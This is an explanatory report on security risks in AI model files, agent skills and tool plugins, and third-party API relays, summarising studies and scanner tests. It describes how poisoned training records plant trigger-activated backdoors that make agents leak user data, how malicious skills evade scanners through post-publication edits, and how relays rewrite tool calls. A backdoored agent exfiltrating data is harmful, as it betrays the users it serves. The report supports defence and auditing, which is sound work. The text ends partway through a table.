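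A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether it is dangerous to open depends on how the publisher saved them. Many files made with PyTorch, a popular library for building models, use pickle, a format built into Python that can store almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include importing a function by name and calling it. A legitimate model file calls functions that rebuild arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that runs a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of whoever opened it.

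Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, has no place for such an instruction. The file starts with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function that the file names. An attacker could still look for a bug in the loading program, as with any program that reads files, but can't simply write a command into the weights.

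This protection covers only the weights file. A model's page on a hub may also offer Python code that defines how the model works, and some loading programs run that code if the user agrees. Someone who chooses safetensors but lets that code run is exposed again. PyTorch has also made pickle files safer. Since version 2.6, its loading function has by default accepted only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. If an older model fails to load as a result, the user can switch the restriction off, and a coding assistant may well suggest doing so.

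A scanner can list the functions a pickle file would call without calling them. A function that starts another program is suspicious in a model file, but some harmless models also use unusual functions, so a count of "unsafe" files on a model hub can include malware, researchers' demonstrations and ordinary models that someone saved carelessly. An attacker can also look for a dangerous function that the scanner's developers overlooked. Converting a file to safetensors removes the danger for later users, but whoever converts it usually has to load the original once and should do so in an isolated environment.

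### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A safe file format does not guarantee that the model will behave safely. Weights can't run commands by themselves, but an agent controlled by a model acts on what the model writes. An attacker who influences training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, further trained small open models on records of agents handling customer-service requests or using websites. They added poisoned records in which an agent met a trigger and then sent the user's information to an outside server. With 100 poisoned records added to about 4,000 clean ones, the customer-service agent leaked data in 97 per cent of tests. With 80 it did so in 1 per cent, and with 40 it never did. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained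 on clean data, so a buyer who tested only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

Boisvert and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. If that holds generally, a developer can't offset the poisoned documents by collecting more clean data, and an attacker needs a few hundred documents rather than a fixed share of the training set. The agent experiments roughly fit this finding, although their tasks differed. The web dataset was about eleven times as large as the customer-service one, but the smallest number of poisoned records that had any effect was only about three times as large (225, compared with 80). Model size gave no protection in the range tested, since 200 poisoned records worked as well on a model with 32 billion parameters as on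 one with 7 billion.

A backdoor can survive the further training that developers often give a downloaded model. After further training on clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in the customer-service tests and every time on the web. The starting models were heavily poisoned, with a quarter to a half of their training records malicious. Lighter poisoning might be easier to remove, although one result suggests that it may not be. A model with 5 per cent poisoned data went through three rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. It got better at the tasks, but the leak rate stayed at almost 100 per cent. The trigger never appeared during this training, so nothing penalised the leak.

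An attacker can corrupt a model without access to its training data. Many developers record a strong model using websites or tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of those pages and tool replies. The strong model followed them, and the cheaper model learned to do the same from the recordings. After this training, the share of customer-service tests in which the hidden instructions fooled the cheaper model rose from 17 to 100 per cent. In web tests, it rose from 41 to 92 per cent.

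Four guardrail models, which are trained to spot harmful content, each caught less than 8 per cent of the directly poisoned records in the training data. The one that caught the most also flagged 52 per cent of the harmless customer-service records, because those contained addresses and card numbers. On recordings from the poisoned web pages, another guardrail model caught 69 per cent with no false alarms. That still left more than 370 poisoned records, and 225 had been enough to have some effect.

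Another kind of detector examines the model rather than the data, learning what normal activity inside the model looks like and flagging departures from it. It caught every attack but also flagged 97 per cent of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, which makes it useless in practice. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal activity they gave it, which differed from the test tasks. Better examples might help, but someone who has just downloaded a model for a new job may not have any.

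The researchers tried only one detector of this kind, so hidden behaviour may be easier to find than their results suggest, but none of the checks they tested could reliably show that a downloaded model was safe. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. An agent that can contact only approved servers can't send data to an unknown one, although an attacker could still train it to delete files or to email the data through an approved account. The researchers ran these attacks in a laboratory, so the results don't show how many models on public hubs contain a backdoor.

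### How a plugin acts through text and code

Plugins don't have to change the model. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, usually called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as searching a database or sending a message, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In both cases the model reads text that explains when and how to use the plugin, and the computer may run code that comes with it.

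Malicious text has to persuade the user or agent to act, for example by claiming that they must install another program first, whereas malicious code runs as soon as the agent calls the function that contains it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats these as separate attacks even when they arrive in the same file. They need different defences, because a model that has learned to ignore suspicious instructions will still call a function that looks useful, and a program that searches for malicious code may miss malicious text. The review found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had directly tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them.

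A plugin can usually do whatever the agent can. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *MalTool* that a tool normally can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them on. But it inherits the agent's access to files, including stored passwords, keys and the agent's memory. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. If the agent runs under the user's own account, a weather plugin may be able to read the user's email. Giving the agent a separate account with limited access reduces what a plugin can reach.

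Most skills contain only text, with no scripts. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three hubs. On ClawHub, the hub for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, 44 per cent of skills contained a script, compared with 12 to 16 per cent elsewhere. When a skill has no script, a scanner has to assess what the instructions would lead an agent to do.

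Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78 per cent of the skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had no stars or comments. They also found signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network, in 85 per cent of the skills they could read. The second figure overstates the danger because they searched mainly for text patterns, so a web address could count as a sign of network access. Still, the two findings suggest that users get little public feedback from each other on skills that can take such actions.

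### How many skills are malicious

The best-known count comes from the security company Koi. Its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit that found 341 malicious skills among all 2,857 then on ClawHub. Koi counted skills that led users to malware, opened a hidden way into the computer or stole passwords and keys, and it says a researcher confirmed every case. Most of the 341 posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, and told the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was malware.

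Other counts used much looser definitions.

| Who counted | What and when | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All of ClawHub, early 2026 | Skills it confirmed as malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, update of 16 February 2026 | Skills it identified as malicious | 824 of more than 10,700 (about 7.7%) |
| Bitdefender, as Unit 42 reports | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% |
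| The hubs' own scanners, as Holzbauer and colleagues report | ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, March 2026 | Skills marked as suspicious | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Flagged skills with a GitHub project to compare them with | Cases that still looked suspicious after the comparison | 15 of 2,887 (0.52%) |

Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign. The other six made up 0.2 per cent of the 2,857 skills. One attacker can therefore raise the percentage sharply by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills, and a cleanup can lower it again. The number of malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but their share fell because the hub grew even faster. By late June ClawHub had 65,175 listings, so a percentage from February is a poor guide to the hub a few months later.

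The hubs' figures are hard to believe as counts of malware. If nearly half of ClawHub's skills had been malicious in March, most people who installed a few at random would have encountered an attack. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected false alarms. A skill that runs system commands may look dangerous alone but make sense in a project for managing servers, so they checked whether each flagged skill's purpose fitted the surrounding code and documentation, and whether the project had a history, activity and users. They also had people inspect a sample.

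After this comparison, only 0.52 per cent of the flagged cases (not of all skills) still looked suspicious. This doesn't contradict Koi's findings, because the method only works for skills with a surrounding GitHub project. ClawHub stores skills itself, so many of the skills in the campaign Koi reported may have had no project to compare. An attacker can also supply a convincing project by copying a real one.

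Other researchers had reported serious flaws or vulnerabilities in 9 to 26 per cent of skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Those counts could include honest mistakes, such as careless handling of passwords, which can expose users even when the publisher means no harm.

Zenity, another security company, found a campaign on skills.sh, a hub run by the cloud company Vercel. In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a family of skills that impersonated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and made agents run a program that stole passwords and keys. The hub's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack reached. The counters don't identify separate users, and some of the installs date from before the skills became malicious. The total may also count the same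 people several times, because the skills refer to one another and several of them showed nearly 300,000 installs each.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other skills that were malicious or behaved dangerously, along with hundreds of reserved but empty package names. "Dozens" is difficult to turn into a rate because Zenity Labs describes testing a large batch of skills, not the whole hub, and Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* puts the number of skills on skills.sh at more than a million.

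Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products, for which a high number is good publicity. Koi introduced its own skill checker in the same post as its audit, and Zenity (2026) announced its findings together with a free scanning service. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of skills, is unusually frank about the problem and discloses that its authors' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner, that no third party evaluated the scanner, and that the full results will not be released. These commercial interests don't make the findings false. Koi published the names of the skills it counted, so others can check them, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported.

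Independent researchers have confirmed that malicious skills exist, but they have not confirmed Koi's percentage. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a scan of nearly 100,000 skills by Yi Liu and colleagues, who confirmed that some were malicious by observing their behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that malicious tools are uncommon in practice. The academic work suggests that malicious skills are a small but real problem, and that occasional campaigns can briefly fill a noticeable part of a hub.

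There is less evidence about tool servers. Hu and colleagues collected 10,573 tools from three hubs. Two of the researchers read the code of 200 tools that at least one scanner had flagged, and found none that were explicitly malicious. If those 200 were representative, probably no more than about 1.5 per cent of the flagged tools were malicious, though the two readers could have missed well-hidden attacks.

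### How often scanners are wrong

Measuring errors requires knowing which plugins are malicious, so Hu and colleagues made their own malicious plugins. They had language models write 1,300 tools that each did one of 13 harmful things, such as stealing files, deleting records or using up the computer's processing power. They also inserted the same malicious functions into 5,727 real tools, which still worked normally in all 130 cases they tried. For comparison, they kept 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories and treated them as harmless.

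The table averages their results over the 13 harmful behaviours and over all the harmless repositories.

| Scanner | How it works | Missed: malicious tools on their own | Missed: malice inside real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Combines many antivirus engines | 100% | Almost 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | Searches Python code for insecure patterns | 41% | 14% | 63% |
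| Semgrep | Searches code with rules for malicious patterns | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | Uses an LLM to examine agent tools | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Uses an LLM to examine agent tools | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Uses an LLM to examine agent tools | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six together | Flags a tool if any scanner does | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Surprisingly, most scanners seem to detect malicious code better when it is hidden inside a real tool. This is partly because they flag so many real tools anyway. Bandit flags 63 per cent of the harmless repositories, so a malicious function placed in one of them often counts as detected because of something the original author wrote. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added code may also stand out more against ordinary code.

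Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. The six scanners together reached 81 per cent, the best result in the comparison. But the test contained about six malicious samples for every harmless repository, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 86 per cent. On a real hub, most tools are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tools are malicious, all of them hidden inside useful ones. At the rates in the table, the six scanners together would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 66,000 other tools. Cisco's scanner would catch only 37, but it would raise about 600 false alarms, few enough for a team to review.

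Each scanner may also be better at some tasks than its average suggests. Cisco's missed only 5 per cent of the standalone tools that sent the user's requests to an outside server, and 1 per cent of those that misused stolen passwords. But it missed 97 per cent of those that only searched for passwords, and every one that encrypted the user's files. It might be useful to a firm that cares mainly about data leaving its network. VirusTotal's result is a poor guide to how well it detects known malware, because the tools in the test were newly written. It might well recognise the program in Koi's main campaign, a password stealer that criminals sell to one another, if someone submitted the program itself, but the skill contained only instructions for getting it.

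Tests on skills give results as uneven as those on tool servers. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner, a separate product, caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones. A backdoor detector raised more alerts on average for harmless skills than for malicious ones. In *AgentTrap* (2026), which used a different set of skills, Cisco's static analyser caught only 26 of 91 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 50 harmless ones. The test sets and settings differed, so neither result is a general measure of the product, and buyers should be wary of any single catch rate in an advertisement.

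The most encouraging result also comes from *AgentTrap*, where an LLM that read the skill files caught 80 of the 91 malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 50 harmless ones. VirusTotal caught none of the malicious skills. However, the researchers built both the LLM check and the set of skills they tested it on, and the check may do less well on skills from attackers who know about it.

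Test sets can differ from a real hub, so Xiong and Zhang examined the verdicts that ClawHub displays. Three scanners had each judged 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 (38 per cent). To check the verdicts, two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. By their judgement, the scanners caught between 22 and 61 per cent of the skills that deserved a flag. A majority vote of the three scanners was not a reliable substitute for human judgement either.

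The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so a scanner designed to look only for malware could miss many of these skills and still work as intended. The 180 skills also came from a pool of 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier archive, so the rates may not hold for the rest of ClawHub. The disagreement between scanners still covers most of the hub, and a user who sees "no problem found" from one scanner may get a different result from another.

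Many false alarms occur because honest skills can behave like malicious ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research, includes a security scan with 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that fire when a skill both reads a stored setting and contacts the network. A skill that steals keys does this, but so does any honest skill that uses its own access key to call its own service. This explanation comes from the library's developers, who have an obvious interest in dismissing the findings, but it is convincing. To tell the two apart, a scanner has to check which key the skill reads, where it sends the key and whether that fits the skill's stated purpose. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool's description with its code for the same reason.

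If most alerts are false, people learn to ignore them. Scanners are still useful for deciding what a person should examine first, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

### Why a clean scan goes out of date

A scan covers only the files that existed when it ran. Some hubs, including ClawHub, store copies of skills, but skills.sh lists skills that are stored in other people's GitHub repositories. The repository owners can change those skills after a scan without uploading anything to the hub. Repositories also change without any attack. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills that the hubs listed, 21,800 were no longer in the listed repositories.

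The false Paperclip skills show how an attacker can evade an initial scan by changing a skill after it is published. They first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026 as unchanged copies of the real ones, so even a perfect scanner would have passed them. On 11 July the attacker added the malicious instructions. By then users had installed the skills, and the hub listed them as trending. They stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

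The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The packages and the skills stole similar data, so the difference in detection probably depends more on how many people monitor each hub than on how well the attacker hid the malware. PyPI has had years to attract companies and volunteers who examine new uploads, while skill hubs are much newer.

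Someone other than the author can sometimes take over a legitimate skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that skill hubs still linked to and that an outsider could have claimed. They affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installs. Anyone who claimed such a repository could have put new content behind a familiar listing, whose earlier reviews and install counts would have referred to the original skill.

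Rescanning after every change closes part of this gap, but some changes happen outside the skill's files. The false Paperclip instructions told the agent to fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it, and the attacker could replace that program at any time. The main skill files also looked harmless, because the harmful instruction was in a second document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A scanner that read only the main file would have missed it.

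Zenity's service runs skills in an isolated environment and observes what they do, which can reveal a program that is downloaded only when the skill runs. But a test can miss an attack. If the test doesn't include a request to install Paperclip, the agent may never open the second document, and a cautious attacker can serve a harmless program to anyone who looks like a researcher.

A firm can avoid unexpected changes to the skill itself by keeping its own copy of the version it reviewed, including every document the skill refers to, and recording a digest of each file. An agent that loads only files matching those digests would have kept using the clean version from 5 July. A signature alone would not have helped, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed the new version. A fixed copy also does not protect against a program the skill downloads while running. To guard against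 that, the firm has to restrict which servers the agent can contact and keep valuable passwords out of its reach.

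## Audits of model APIs: whether the service delivers the model it names

Customers can't use digests to check a hosted model, because they never hold its files. An auditor has to judge from the answers whether they came from the named model. Substituting another model affects security as well as value for money. For example, small models invent package names far more often than large ones, so a relay that secretly switches a developer to a small model exposes them to more slopsquatting.

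### What a relay can read and change

To use a relay, a customer replaces the official provider's web address with the relay's in a program's settings. The program then opens an encrypted connection to the relay, which opens another to the official provider. The relay decrypts the request between the two connections, so it can read everything the request contains, including source code and any passwords in files that an agent has opened. If the relay only copies this material, the copying cannot be detected from the answer.

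The relay can also change what passes through it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an operator can rewrite the customer's instructions, choose another model, alter its settings, edit the answer and misreport the number of tokens. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a relay may drop the early part of a long conversation. It tests for this with a 25-turn conversation that gives the model a preference, moves to other subjects, changes the preference and asks for it again at the end. Among ten commercial relays, it found cases of poor memory, substituted models and charges that differed from the advertised prices.

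Changes to a model's reply are most dangerous when the customer is running an agent, because the reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use some other function, which the agent carries out. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post about a study of 428 relays, gives an example in which a relay changes `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts`. The altered command is well formed and uses the normal registry, so a filter that checks only web addresses lets it through, and the developer gets the attacker's package instead of the correct one the model recommended.

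Relays can also buy access from one another. In another of Crosley's examples, a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, buys from an aggregator, which sends requests through a third relay to the company that runs the model. The customer chooses only the reseller and can't see the others. Each relay can read and change the request, and an honest relay may unknowingly pass on an answer from the wrong model.

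Some changes that relays make are part of the service, such as translating between formats, reusing stored answers, or switching to a fallback model that the customer has accepted.

### Why the name and the bill prove little

An API reply usually includes the name of the model, but a relay can write any name there. Asking the model is not much more reliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open models could give their family and developer but correctly answered fewer than 5 per cent of questions about details such as their size. Models' answers about their identity also became much less reliable when a hidden instruction said they were Llama, a model from Meta. A relay can use the same kind of instruction to make a cheap model identify itself as an expensive one.

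A relay also calculates the bill from information it supplies itself, multiplying the number of tokens it reports by the price of the model it claims to have used. Checking the arithmetic therefore won't reveal whether it answered with a cheaper model than the one it charged for. Customers can count the tokens in their own request, but they can't see any text the relay added before passing the request on.

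### How auditors compare answers

Auditors therefore send the same questions to the relay and to a source they trust, usually the official provider, and compare the answers.

A fingerprint test uses questions that different models tend to answer differently. LLMmap, one such tool, compares a service's answers with those of each model in a reference collection and picks the closest model. Unlike a matching file digest, a fingerprint match shows only a statistical resemblance. If the real model is missing from the collection, the tool may pick a similar one.

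Another method compares the whole distribution of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to both services and measures how often the answers have the same token in the same position. The auditor then shuffles the two sets of answers together many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. This test can detect a previously unseen model, but it can't identify the model or distinguish a substitution from a change in settings. It also loses statistical power quickly when the substitute is similar to the named model. When a compressed version of the same model supplied 20 per cent of the answers, Cai and colleagues detected it only about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than the test would flag an honest service.

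An accuracy test uses questions that the named model gets right and likely substitutes get wrong. Wu and colleagues began with 96 questions about recent events and tasks near the limits of what models can do. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and three cheaper models each question three times. For each named model, they kept the questions that it answered correctly at least twice and that at least two of the cheaper models got wrong at least twice. This left 25 questions per named model, and they asked each one five times per service.

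### How partial substitution hides

A relay can send only some of its requests to a cheaper model. Suppose, as an illustration, that the named model answers 90 per cent of an auditor's questions correctly and the substitute answers 50 per cent. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the substitution and accepts a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest relay. If the test looks only for a lower score, the number of questions needed on each side is roughly

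*n* = 6.18 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* is the official service's expected score, *b* is the relay's, and 6.18 follows from the two chosen error rates.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Relay's expected score | Questions per side |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | About 13 |
| Half | 70% | About 46 |
| One in four | 80% | About 155 |
| One in ten | 86% | About 810 |

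A relay that substitutes another model on one request in ten saves a tenth as much as one that does so on every request, but the auditor needs about 60 times as many questions to catch it. The gap in scores shrinks from 40 points to 4, and the formula for the number of questions divides by the square of the gap.

An audit needs fewer questions when the named model and the substitute differ more in how often they answer them correctly. If the named model scored 98 per cent and the substitute 20 per cent, about 110 questions per side would be enough to detect substitution of one request in ten. The formula assumes that answers are independent, but asking the same question five times gives less information than asking five different ones.

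Wu and colleagues checked their own test by mixing official answers with answers from the cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10 per cent of the answers sold as Opus 5, they detected it in 94 per cent of simulations. When GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra for 10 per cent of answers, they never detected it. They detected it in 4 per cent of simulations when Luna supplied 25 per cent of answers, and in 78 per cent when it supplied half. Luna's knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events can't separate them. All these detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same answers from the cheaper models.

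A dishonest provider can also try to detect audits. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends well-known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can make this harder by using unpublished questions that resemble ordinary requests.

### Honest differences that look like substitution

Two honest companies can run the same model with different settings. One may allow more random word choices, while another discourages repetition or adds a system prompt. These settings change the output, so an auditor who compares a service with a single reference setup can mistake an unfamiliar setting for another model.

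Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test that allows for these differences. The auditor needs a local copy of the named model and proceeds in four steps:

1. Collect answers, for example 200, and use the local copy to calculate how improbable the words in each answer are, compared with what the model would normally write.
2. Adjust the local copy's temperature, which controls randomness, until the answers as a whole look about as probable as its own. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect.
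3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. Answers from a different model are more likely to stand out in this way.
4. Flag the service only if the count is higher than would be usual under any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that ran the open models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They judged these services honest from their documentation and a short check of their settings. None failed more than 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. But when the researchers excluded settings that discourage repetition from the setups counted as legitimate, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 per cent of short-answer audits. Another service, which openly adds its own instructions, failed 79 per cent of short-answer audits and 99 per cent of long-answer audits, even with the full set of setups.

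The researchers then replaced some of the answers with answers from other models, in 16 combinations of substitute, named model and answer length. With 200 requests, the results were:

| Share of answers replaced | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | Above 50% in 9 of 16 combinations |
| 10% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 |
| 25% | At least 73% in 15 of 16 |

The exception at the 25 per cent rate was the previous release of Qwen, run on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Mei and colleagues detected it only 7 per cent of the time, and doubling the number of requests did not help. When another company ran the same release, they detected it 98 per cent of the time at the 25 per cent rate, so the substitute's settings matter as well as the named model's.

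An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. It requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on models with private weights, such as Astra and Opus 5. TokenRhythm Technologies both developed the method and ran the evaluation, so independent tests would be useful.

### Seventeen services behind 187 research papers

Researchers who study language models also use relays. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a model through an API, 21 used what the paper calls a shadow API, a relay that sells access on its own credentials, does not document where it gets the model, and bypasses the official provider's regional limits. A GitHub search for these relays' addresses found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which were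 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some official services are unavailable. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services with eight models each, giving 24 endpoints (one model at one service). LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83 per cent) to a model other than the one named. Three more were an unusually poor match for the named model. The distribution test found a significant difference between the relay's answers and the official ones in 40 of 66 comparisons.

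The researchers checked both methods on services whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while the distribution test wrongly flagged about 5 per cent and missed 19 per cent. At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm rather than 11. But the check used only three honest services, too few to represent the variety of settings that honest relays use.

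Some of the 11 mismatches are more suspicious than others. Four pointed to small open models, as one would expect if a relay were cutting costs. Another four pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay has less to gain from that, although one charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently supplying the newer 2.5 Flash.

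Some matches are doubtful. LLMmap matched the model sold as GPT-5 at two services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet the services' scores on a difficult mathematics contest were only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5's official score. A model of that size is unlikely to score that high. LLMmap may have picked the wrong model, or the small model may have answered only some of the requests.

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent at the official provider to about 37 per cent at the services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the right model but reduced its reasoning to save money. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

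Such differences can also distort safety research. In one test of attempts to make Gemini 2.5 Flash give harmful answers, responses from the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the relays scored about 0.67. A researcher who used one of those relays would have underestimated how vulnerable the official model was.

### Attacks through 428 relays

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks rather than substituted models. They bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley reports that they connected a coding agent to each relay in an isolated environment, gave it programming tasks, ran every command the relay returned and recorded the effects. They also gave the relays access to the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and login keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, then watched for anyone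 using them.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50, so its owner lost little, but the same access could expose a firm's cloud account. The comparison between paid and free relays is very weak evidence because the sample is so small. One in 28 is 3.6 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 18 per cent.

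These counts are minimums. A relay that copied a key and kept it for later would not appear in the table. Two of the free relays attacked only under certain conditions. One changed commands only after 50 requests, and the other only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project used Rust or Go. An auditor who sent 20 requests from a Python project would have passed both relays. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that such a relay can behave normally during a short test.

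An honest relay operator can also put customers at risk. The researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other relays began sending real customers' traffic through these, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have run code on the customers' computers. Running one's own relay does not remove the danger, because the relay software can itself be compromised, as LiteLLM was in March 2026.

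Customers can make agents refuse any command that fetches from an unapproved address or installs an unapproved package. Crosley reports that such a filter blocked every altered command in the researchers' simulated tests and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the filter and placed the malicious file at an approved address got past it every time. The filter can't protect secrets the relay has already read, so customers also need to keep passwords out of the traffic.

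Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers did not test services sold to large firms. The study therefore shows that these attacks happen, but not how often a typical business customer would encounter one.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues bought access to Astra and Opus 5 through 20 relays, half of which charged less than the official price. They compared the relays' answers with official ones, then repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later with fresh official answers.

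In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten because their accuracy on at least one model differed from that of the official service. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it suggests a link with price but does not establish one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints, though a sample that small could easily miss one. In both studies, some relays that charged at least the official price gave different results from the official service, so paying more does not guarantee the same results.

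The flagged gaps varied widely in size. The worst relay got 41 per cent of the Opus 5 questions right, compared with 100 per cent at the official provider. Another relay was flagged for scoring 94 per cent on Astra's questions when the official service scored 99 per cent, and that gap was gone in the second round.

The researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds, five only in the first, two only in the second, and 19 in neither. The researchers did not test the official service against itself in the same way, so they can't say how many flags would change if the relay stayed the same.

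In one of the new cases, a relay that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round but scored about 25 points below it in the second. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model, although the test can't identify which one.

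The researchers also found problems other than accuracy. In the first round, they told the models not to use tools, but four relays still returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none. The calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and the researchers did not run them. An application that ran every returned call would have violated its own restriction, so it needs to reject forbidden calls itself. None of the relays returned a tool call in the second round.

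Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, while three relays reported about 4,400, including exactly 4,224 tokens from a cache of earlier input. Either a long block of hidden instructions or false accounting would explain the higher count.

Wu and colleagues could compare account balances with reported use at six relays, and the charges matched the reported use to the cent. One of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. At that relay's prices, the input for the 36-token question cost about 17 times what it should have, though still less than a tenth of a cent. A firm that sends millions of short requests would notice the difference, but checking only the price per token would not reveal it.

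The researchers also asked the relays for code and installation instructions, and checked 3,332 replies for malicious packages, commands and links. Automatic checks flagged 91 replies, which the researchers read and judged harmless. If the replies were independent, the true rate of malicious additions that this method could confirm would be below 0.09 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is only weak evidence about attacks on agents, because the test used single requests without secrets or working tools, so it could not detect a relay that changes only tool calls.

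### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The three studies counted different things in different markets.

| Study | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three relays popular with researchers | Fingerprint matched another model | 11 of 24 |
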